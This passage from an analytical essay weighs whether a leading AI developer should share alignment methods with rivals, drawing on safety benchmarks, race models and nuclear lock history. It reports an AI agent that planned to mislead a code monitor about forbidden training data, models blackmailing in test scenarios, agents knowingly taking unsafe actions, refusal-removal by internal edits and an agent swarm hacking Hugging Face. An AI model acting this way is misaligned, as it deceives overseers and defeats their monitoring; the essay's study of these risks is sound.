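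The table is a poor guide to what is safe to share, because it shows how safety scores change as models become more capable, whereas a leader needs to know what happens to capability when a rival applies a safety method. Larger models know more about ethics, but teaching a model about ethics is unlikely to improve its chemistry. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, but a company with a good defence against them may be able to sell its model to a bank. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

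Newer results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and ranked them using two tests of academic knowledge. More knowledgeable models did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). Knowledge had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08).

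With about 40 models, the figure for blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks rose to 0.34. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that the relationships changed. Small samples can be very misleading here. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but it vanished when they tested 18. *Safetywashing* used 26 models, which is not many more than 18.

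One finding suggests that safety is at least partly separable from capability. Models from different developers had different safety scores even when they scored about the same on knowledge tests. Developers' training choices may explain this, though the models could also have differed in abilities that the tests didn't measure.

An agent can also recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and notes several in which this happened. Some of the benchmarks give preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If that holds up, a rival will need safety methods more as its models become more capable, and cannot count on capability gains to make them safe.

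### What each method gives away

These correlations are too general to show whether a leader should share a particular method. It is more useful to ask what the rival would need to know to use the method, and what it could learn about the leader's models, data or training in the process.

| Method | What the rival needs | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | The training steps, instructions for the people rating answers, and ideally their ratings | What customers ask for, which answers they value, and how the leader trains its models |
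| Written principles | The principles and how training uses them | The behaviour the leader wants, but little about its models |
| Interpretability | Techniques and software for studying a model's internal workings | Design details and weaknesses, if the leader includes findings about its own models |
| Evaluations for dangerous behaviour | Test scenarios and scoring rules | What the leader worries about, and its models' failures if it includes results |
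| Monitoring | What to look for and how to respond | How the leader's systems have misbehaved, and what its monitors miss |
| Safety cases | The structure of the argument and the evidence it requires | Capabilities, test results and security measures, if the leader shares a completed case |

Sharing **preference training** probably gives away the most capability. The published steps are only part of what made InstructGPT work. OpenAI's researchers also screened the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for them and used a shared chat room to answer their questions about difficult cases. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so a rival that received the full data would learn what those customers wanted. It would also get thousands of rated answers without paying for them. A leader could give away less by sharing only the ratings that concern dangerous requests. The rival could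 then teach its model when to refuse without learning as much about making it useful.

**Written principles** are much easier to share, since a rival can read them in an afternoon. But constitutional AI uses a model to judge responses against those principles, so the results depend partly on how well the rival's model judges. If the leader offered its own model as the judge, training on that feedback might transfer some of its abilities to the rival's model, as in distillation.

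**Interpretability** tools can help a rival even if the leader keeps its model private, because the rival can use them on its own models. They may directly improve the rival's capabilities if understanding how a model works suggests a better way to build one. They can also be used to remove safeguards. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that made models harder to jailbreak, partly by editing an internal pattern that controls refusal. Someone else can edit the same pattern to stop a model from refusing requests.

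**Evaluations** for bad behaviour, such as deception, reveal little about how to build a powerful model. Tests of dangerous knowledge are closer to capability tests, as the strong correlation for WMDP suggests. The rival also needs to know how far it can trust a score. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. A model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored.

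**Monitoring** is harder to share in detail, because anyone who knows exactly what a monitor checks can try to evade it. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents had to get their code past a monitor before running it. One agent planned to describe its training data as generic to hide that the data copied a forbidden benchmark. A leader could share the general design and let the rival choose its own rules. This would add little to what the rival's system can do, but a good monitor might help the rival indirectly by letting it run many more agents with fewer people watching them.

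A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sharing a blank template reveals almost nothing, but it gives the rival only a list of questions to answer. A completed case might be more helpful, but it is much more sensitive because the evidence that persuades an expert may also help a competitor. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest this.

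For most of these methods, the general technique is safer to share than the leader's own data and results. But a rival that receives only the technique has to adapt it to its own system and test whether it works.

### When AI systems find the methods

The choice about whether to share changes if powerful AI systems do much of the alignment research. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and hallucination, in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours.

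For each attempt, an agent read about earlier work, proposed a method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result. The agents knew the names of most of the tests but never saw the questions, and the researchers kept one test for each failure completely hidden. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on the hidden tests, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, on average after 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the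 best of roughly 150 attempts.

It took a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to find these methods, but a rival with the finished code would need neither that model nor much computing power to run them. Most of the methods trained the small model on its own answers, selected or labelled with simple rules.

The same may be true of much larger models. In another experiment, an agent powered by Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best solution used around 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public data. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

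These scores may overstate how well the agent's solution works, because the agent was trying to do well on this kind of audit. They also cover only ten failures, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Still, if such a small set of examples works even moderately well, a leading developer could send it to a rival without sending the model that found it or any private customer data.

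The leader would still have to check whether a method also improves capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's scores on knowledge, maths or following instructions, but the leader would need to look for increases too. It would also need to consider indirect gains, since fixing some of the failures, such as hallucination and obeying instructions hidden in a web page, would make a rival's model easier to sell.

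Sharing the means of finding new alignment methods is a much bigger step than sharing the methods themselves. The code that runs the agents is already public, but it needs a strong model, and a rival with access to one could use that model for many other things. Someone could also replace the safety tests with hacking tests, and the agents could then search for ways to train a model to be better at hacking.

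Published alignment research may also become more useful to rivals that have strong models. When the researchers removed the agents' initial literature review from a run on sycophancy, the best method achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. They tried this only once, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But the result suggests that a rival's AI researchers could build on a leader's papers, including papers that few of its human staff would have had time to read.

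A rival without a strong model would depend on others for new alignment methods as its systems changed. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. A rival that had received only finished methods might therefore build systems too capable for them before the leader had anything better to send.

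## Whether fear of an unaligned system makes a rival cautious

A government that expects its planned AI system to escape its control and kill everyone, including its own leaders, has a very good reason not to build it. If the leading developer gives the government a working alignment method, that reason disappears and the government may go ahead. Sharing the method would then have prevented no accident, because the government would not have built the system without it, and would have helped a government that might misuse a powerful system to get one.

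In a less secretive version of the fear argument for secrecy, the leading developer publishes its evidence of the danger, such as records of its own models deceiving their testers, but withholds the remedy. This should make rivals more afraid. Karnofsky also wanted to spread warnings widely, but he would normally have shared the remedy too.

The argument works only if fear strongly deters the rival. In the base case of the worked calculation, fear had to stop the rival in about six out of ten cases where the rival would otherwise have deployed a system.

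### What the rival has to believe

Fear will stop a rival only if the rival believes that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, that its own system could be the cause, and that nobody else will build such a system if the rival stops.

Some political leaders reject the first of these beliefs. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", Claims Journal reported. A government that thinks this way will build its system with or without the leading developer's alignment method, so withholding the method only makes an accident more likely.

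Evidence of danger might change such a government's mind, but the evidence would come from a competitor. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and called for a coordinated way to slow or pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had filed to sell shares to the public three days earlier and released two new models five days later, and quoted an analyst who wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. This was an academic view, not Chinese policy, but it shows how easily a warning can look like a sales pitch. A leader that published evidence of the danger but withheld the remedy would invite even more suspicion, because it would be asking others to stop while it had what it needed to continue.

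A rival might accept that AI is dangerous and still trust its own engineers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned against dismissing the Hugging Face hack as one company's failure and urged every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also wrote that he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Fear might lead a rival with the same confidence in itself to build more carefully, but it would not lead that rival to stop.

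The belief that nobody else will build is probably the hardest to hold. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. One of them, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

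Stafford and colleagues describe a good historical comparison. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The physicists went ahead partly because the United States had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

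Keeping an alignment method secret can make a rival less cautious. If the rival learns that the leader can align its systems, it has to expect the leader to build them. A rival that would rather risk building an unaligned system than live in a world the leader dominates may then hurry, despite being afraid of its own system.

### One confident builder is enough

Even if most rivals are afraid, the least frightened one may still build the system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem, which it calls the "unilateralist's curse". Several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each relies on its own estimate of whether the action would do good. If the action is harmful, most of them will probably realise this, but a single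 agent who wrongly thinks it is beneficial can still go ahead.

Suppose the action would do 1 unit of harm, and the agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single agent then has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. So if ten developers were considering whether to build a dangerous system, fear would stop each one 84% of the time but all ten only 18% of the time.

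These figures apply when the agents make their errors independently. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse. But developers are less altruistic than the agents in the model, so one that expects wealth or power from building may go ahead even if it judges the danger correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their data and reasoning, and that each require stronger evidence of benefit when more of the others could act. In one version of their model, each agent should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 units when there are two agents, or more than 1 unit when there are four. This would help developers that want to avoid the unilateralist's curse, but it wouldn't let them restrain a developer that doesn't.

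The curse also threatens the leader's secrecy. If several developers discover the same alignment method, whichever most favours publishing will publish it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and printed it because they thought secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

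*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea of a unilateralist's curse, and notes that people often raise it when they want to stop someone else from doing something. This is fair, since many useful inventions would never have appeared if every sceptic had held a veto. The argument is less reassuring for a system that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

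The curse has mixed implications for a leader deciding whether to share. If one of ten developers will build regardless of the risk, the leader should want that developer to have an alignment method. But the leader may not know which one it is, and giving the method to all ten also removes the fear that was holding the others back.

### Racing towards a disaster that everyone fears

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team knows the danger exactly and nobody wants a disaster. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest-scoring team builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

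A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, its payoff depends on the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Teams cut safety a little to improve their chance of winning, and their rivals respond by doing the same. How far they go depends partly on how much their capabilities differ. If the teams differ greatly, cutting safety rarely changes who wins, so they have less reason to cut it. If they are almost identical, they take almost no precautions, even though a disaster is then nearly certain.

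Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a few cases. The capability range is the largest possible gap between two teams, on a scale where a team gains 1 point by giving up all safety.

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, range 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, range 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
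| Two teams, range 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, range 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, more information tends to increase the danger, and teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability. When they know everyone's, the leading team takes just enough care that the runner-up has no reason to cut its own safety to compete. At an enmity of 1, a leader 0.8 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a leader 0.3 points ahead chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The last row is an exception because a team that can see it is well ahead may stop taking risks with safety.

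In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with their new models, so the last column probably describes today's race better.

The model contains no alignment method, but it is easy to add one that reduces how much precautions slow a team down. Halving that slowdown has the same effect as doubling the capability range. With five teams that know one another's capability, at an enmity of 1, it reduces the risk from 67% to 45%. Sharing such a method therefore helps in this model, but some of the benefit can be lost if sharing also shows the rival that it has nearly caught up, or lets it catch up.

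The model shows that shared fear may not make competitors careful. However, no team in it can stay out of the race, so it doesn't test whether fear would keep one of them from building at all.

### When better safety makes a disaster more likely

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states compete to be the first to use a new military technology successfully. Each state has a level of knowledge from one to three and some chance of moving up a level in every period. At level three, it can use the technology safely. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at level two can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

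Each state loses 1 in a disaster and less than 1 if it loses the race, so both would rather lose the race than have a disaster. Fear of a disaster can therefore be strong enough to make them wait, and a safety improvement can remove that fear.

In one example, the leader starts at level two and the rival at level one. Each has a 25% chance per period of learning more, and the leader's weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Solving the model with these values gives the overall chance that the race ends in disaster. When more than one outcome is stable, the table uses the safest.

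| Chance that deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster | Overall risk if losing is 30% as bad as a disaster | Overall risk if losing is 60% as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

When losing is only 30% as bad as a disaster and the most powerful version carries a 25% risk of disaster, both states wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the rival catches up with the leader. If that risk is 18%, the leader deploys the weaker version at once, and both states deploy the most powerful one if the rival catches up. Below about 17%, neither state holds back. For these fairly mild rivals, a safety improvement that cut the risk from 25% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely. Even cutting it to 10% would leave them worse off than they were at 25%.

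When losing is 60% as bad as a disaster, however, both states deploy their most powerful version at every level of risk in the table. Safety improvements can't make them any less cautious, so every improvement reduces the overall risk.

This counts against sharing only with friendly rivals, because in this model a bitter enemy that is already willing to gamble is the recipient most likely to become safer. But the model treats the rival's victory only as a loss to the other state. It leaves out what a hostile government might do to everybody else with a system that works.

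A hostile rival can also become more careful by catching up. If it is behind but has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it may cut corners because it has little to gain from waiting. Once it has caught up with the leader, it can compete using a safer version of the technology. Stafford and colleagues warn against simply helping such rivals catch up, and suggest that reducing hostility between the competitors may work better.

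Stafford and colleagues think fear sometimes restrains governments. They wrote in 2022 that major military powers had held back from fully autonomous weapons, partly because a mistake might kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Making the weapons somewhat safer could persuade those governments to use them while serious risks remained. They therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it greatly reduces the danger.

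This is the risk compensation that earlier sections described, and researchers have measured something like it among taxi drivers. In the 1980s, a Munich taxi company fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which help a driver keep control when braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed the taxis for three years. Those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

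People do not always cancel out the whole benefit of a safety measure by taking more risks. Seat belts, for example, clearly save lives. The Munich drivers also learned what their brakes could do by using them every day. A developer that receives an alignment method may get no such feedback before it relies on the method for something dangerous, so it could add more risk than the method removes.

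### The calls to slow down in 2026

People could mostly only speculate about whether fear slows real developers until 2026, when several developers said publicly that they were afraid. The July petition came in the same month that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Altman told reporters that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

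In September, Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because of the Hugging Face hack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

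He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he described several possible agreements with China, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons;
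- tests of new models for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly under a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

An agreement to keep AI from helping terrorists get biological weapons could work even between governments that don't fear losing control of AI, because neither wants terrorists to have those weapons. An agreement to limit the speed of AI development depends much more on a shared fear of AI itself. Amodei argued that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

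Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed that development should slow down. Trump's "hoax" posts followed within days. His government still took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, had urged the two governments to use a planned September meeting to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. A hotline may help after an accident, but it does not commit either country to slowing down.

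Chinese officials have also acknowledged the danger. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its principles. It is harder to tell whether this has slowed anyone down. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were closing the gap with American ones. The Fudan University analysis expressed doubt that a pause could work. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model in a private data centre, and the technology might change several times before governments finish negotiating.

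On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a wish for higher standards and not to any specific incident. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists other steps that Anthropic described as experiments. The company would stop releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse, move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable.

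Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, waiting 14 days per generation would delay this by only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least at first, but Häggström objects that Anthropic will not wait that long unless its competitors do too. He thinks developers should stop unilaterally and warn the public. A company that did this would also be harder to accuse of using its warnings to get ahead.

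The six-week delay is more substantial. Parekh reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to twelve months. But Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage.

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Most companies have not expressed fear this strongly, but the limits are still only a proposal.

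Stated fear has delayed some training, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. The fear argument depends on developers giving up building powerful AI, and neither company has done so. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

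These delays give the fear argument some support, though. Anthropic is using its six weeks partly to improve alignment. If a competitor gave it a better alignment method, Anthropic might finish sooner and resume training. The main purpose of the delay is to make the model safer, so little would be lost if the method really worked. But a partial method could end the delay early without fixing the problem.

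Developers may also overestimate how much slowing down would help their rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because American models would be less capable. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. If rivals came to share this view, fear of an unaligned system would do more to make them cautious, because a developer that held back would be less certain that another would take its place.

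### Restraint through treaties and threats

Some proposals would have governments restrain developers rather than rely on each developer's fear. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that any superintelligent AI built with present techniques would kill everyone. They want governments to stop all developers from building it, by force if necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people keep using existing AI. Because the members would not trust one another, they would have to verify compliance.

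Fear still matters to this plan, because governments are unlikely to sign such a treaty unless they take the danger seriously. But a verified treaty would deal with the worry that somebody else will build anyway, which keeps fear from making countries cautious when each acts alone. The plan also gives the leader a better reason to publish evidence of danger, since the evidence could help persuade every government, including its own. Publishing a partial alignment method could make a treaty harder to reach if governments took it as a sign that the problem was nearly solved.

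In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government might hold back for this reason even if it had complete confidence in its engineers' ability to align the system.

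A leader that could make this threat would have less need to keep its rivals afraid of their own systems. It could share an alignment method and still deter a rival from using AI to seize power. The rival's neighbours might have more reason to attack, since a system that reliably obeyed its owner would be more useful for dominating them. But the threat works only if other states can find the project in time, and if the rival believes those states would risk war to stop it.

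## Whether a rival can use and trust what it is given: the nuclear record

A rival that receives an alignment method becomes safer only if it can make the method work and trusts it enough to use it. The best evidence on both points comes from nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, the United States has considered giving several rivals the technology that keeps these weapons under their owners' control. Some never got it, even after asking.

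### Locks for nuclear weapons

A *Permissive Action Link* (PAL) is a coded lock that stops people from arming or detonating a nuclear weapon without permission. Before the United States had PALs, inspectors visiting West Germany found an aircraft ready to take off with working American nuclear weapons on board and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot for trying to leave without authority. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the inspection team, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

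The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Later versions included four-digit locks, which let two people each hold half of the code, and electrical switches that a crew could operate from the cockpit. The most advanced type takes a 12-digit code. Its designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing the code, so they made weapons that stop working if anyone tampers with the device or enters too many wrong codes.

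American leaders had a selfish reason to want PALs on Soviet weapons. A missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one fired on orders from Moscow, and a lock would not make the warhead more powerful. So the United States privately gave the Soviet Union basic PAL designs in the early 1960s, during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War.

### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why such transfers often fail when both sides would gain from them. He argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is. With a simple device, the rival needs little more than the idea. A complex device also requires *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people learn through practice and contact with experts, and that documents alone do not convey. The two sides' scientists then have to talk at length, which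 makes them more likely to reveal a secret. They can avoid this much more easily if they already know one another well enough to judge what to say and what to leave out.

PALs became harder to share as they improved. The early ones were combination locks that blocked an electrical circuit, and an engineer could describe one without describing the bomb. But thieves could have wired around these locks, so designers put later ones deep inside the weapon. Explaining where one of these goes and how it detects tampering also reveals part of how the weapon fires.

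| Recipient | Period | Technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | Basic PALs | The United States shared designs privately |
| China | 1990s | PALs | The United States refused, but helped China guard its nuclear material |
| Russia | 1994–2005 | Monitoring systems connected to warheads | Scientists from both countries worked on them together |
| Pakistan | Early 2000s | PALs | The United States did not share them |

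The Russian case fits Ding's explanation best. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists helped the Russians build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of their nuclear weapons. Many of the scientists knew one another from earlier joint work, including experiments in the late 1980s on monitoring nuclear tests. The Americans could therefore help by telling the Russians which engineering approaches would not work, without describing what they had done themselves.

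Chinese and American scientists had much less in common. The chief scientist at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, recalled that his Chinese counterparts had confused PALs with a different technology. The Americans were also unsure how to explain their current PALs without revealing too much about their weapons. Ding writes that the two sides "were still trying to speak the same language" when their exchange ended in 1999.

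### Politics and proliferation

Ding also considers two other explanations. Helping a rival with its nuclear weapons can hurt a government politically at home, and it can increase proliferation risk, for example by spreading weapon secrets or breaking a treaty.

Hostility between governments cannot explain the whole pattern, because the United States helped the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and refused China in the calmer 1990s. But politics seems to have mattered a great deal in the Chinese case. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes that case from the inside. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, and Agnew had directed it earlier. When Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in 1982, his hosts asked for help with PALs. He passed on the request, but US officials refused, saying that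 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The treaty bans helping other countries make nuclear weapons, but the ban does not cover countries that tested one before 1967, as China had, so the objection was stronger for Pakistan.

Chinese scientists asked again in the early 1990s, this time for help with older kinds of PAL, according to Danny Stillman of Los Alamos. The economist Thomas Schelling said that a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics of early PALs within minutes. The United States still refused to share them, which suggests that complexity was not the main obstacle. A plausible reason is that it feared appearing to help China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

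The two countries' scientists began to build the relationships that Ding considers important. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited China's main nuclear weapons institute, where their hosts were keen to work together on weapons safety. But officials in Washington worried about espionage and limited the exchange to subjects such as guarding nuclear material and controlling exports. Hecker writes that his laboratory lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result. The exchange collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China, in the Cox Report, of stealing American weapon designs.

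An attempt to revive it in the following decade failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge wanted the letter to state that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but Hecker reports that the head of the US nuclear weapons agency could get his colleagues to accept only "legal". Official contact on nuclear security has since broken down again, though NTI, a non-profit organisation, brought experts from the two countries together near Beijing in July (NTI, 2026).

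The other cases do little to show which explanation is right. American and Pakistani experts had little history of working together, and Pakistan counts as a country without nuclear weapons under the treaty. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials also feared that PALs would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Every explanation therefore predicts a refusal. Russia differed from China in more than its scientists' relationships. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45, so Russia had less to learn from the Americans. American politicians also had a strong reason to help Russia, because weapons might be stolen from a collapsing state.

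The nuclear record supports only part of Ding's case. Contact between experts clearly helped with complex systems, but it could not overcome determined political opposition, and even simple systems were not always transferred.

Contact can also give away more than the safety device itself. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories worked, because knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful after facts about a weapon go out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons institute along American lines. Hecker nonetheless argues that China made most of its progress on its own, and that by ending the exchange the United States lost one of its few ways of seeing into the Chinese programme. Refusing to share PALs may also have achieved little, since Los Alamos thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with them.

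### Satellites and the need for dialogue

The history of communications satellites partly supports the idea that complex technology requires more contact. In 1964 the United States and its partners founded INTELSAT, an organisation that ran a global satellite network. American and British engineers taught other countries to operate the ground stations, at first through lectures so detailed that they specified which books to keep on the shelves. The operators found this frustrating because they could not ask about their own problems. Around 1980 new satellites required changes to every station's antenna, and the training had to become more of a conversation.

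INTELSAT also shows how a leader can share one part of a technology and keep another. By 1979 the Soviet Union and Cuba had INTELSAT ground stations, but the United States restricted exports of launch equipment, which other countries could have used for missiles. Until 1983 all of INTELSAT's satellites launched from Florida. France disliked depending on American launches and built its own rockets. An AI leader that shared alignment methods but restricted chips would be following a similar strategy, and would give its rivals a similar reason to make their own chips.

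### Suspicion of a gift

A recipient has to worry about what the helper might learn. In 1982, Agnew brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site with his hosts' permission. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. When Sandia proposed a joint seismic experiment in 1996, the Chinese institute that was to take part declined for fear of revealing this kind of information.

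Shared technology may also contain hidden features that could harm the recipient. According to press reports in 2007, Pakistani officials suspected that American devices in their warheads would include a "kill switch".

A case from encryption shows that such fears can be reasonable. In the 2000s the US National Security Agency promoted a method of generating random numbers, called Dual EC, as an international standard. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot guess, but anyone who knew how two of the method's fixed values were related could predict its output. Some cryptographers objected that the method was slow and strange, but the standards bodies deferred to the agency's expertise. Leaked documents exposed the scheme in 2013. A hidden flaw can also hurt the country that planted it. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks disclosed that an unknown attacker had changed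 one of the values in its products and used the weakness to read customers' communications.

The United States had handled an earlier encryption standard much better. In 1997 its standards institute announced an open contest, and cryptographers from 12 countries submitted 15 designs. Other cryptographers then tried to break them and succeeded with five. Two Belgians designed the winner, which American agencies adopted for their own unclassified data. Foreign users could read the design, attack it and write their own version, so they did not have to trust the institute's word.

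### Whether an alignment method is a simple lock

Some alignment methods resemble the early PALs. A rival would need little help to read a set of written principles or to run finished training code, such as the code from Chen and colleagues' experiments. Preference training for a very large model is more like a late PAL, because a paper can convey only some of what OpenAI's researchers learned from working with their contractors. A method that works on one model may also need a lot of adjustment for another, and the rival's engineers would have to recognise when it was going wrong.

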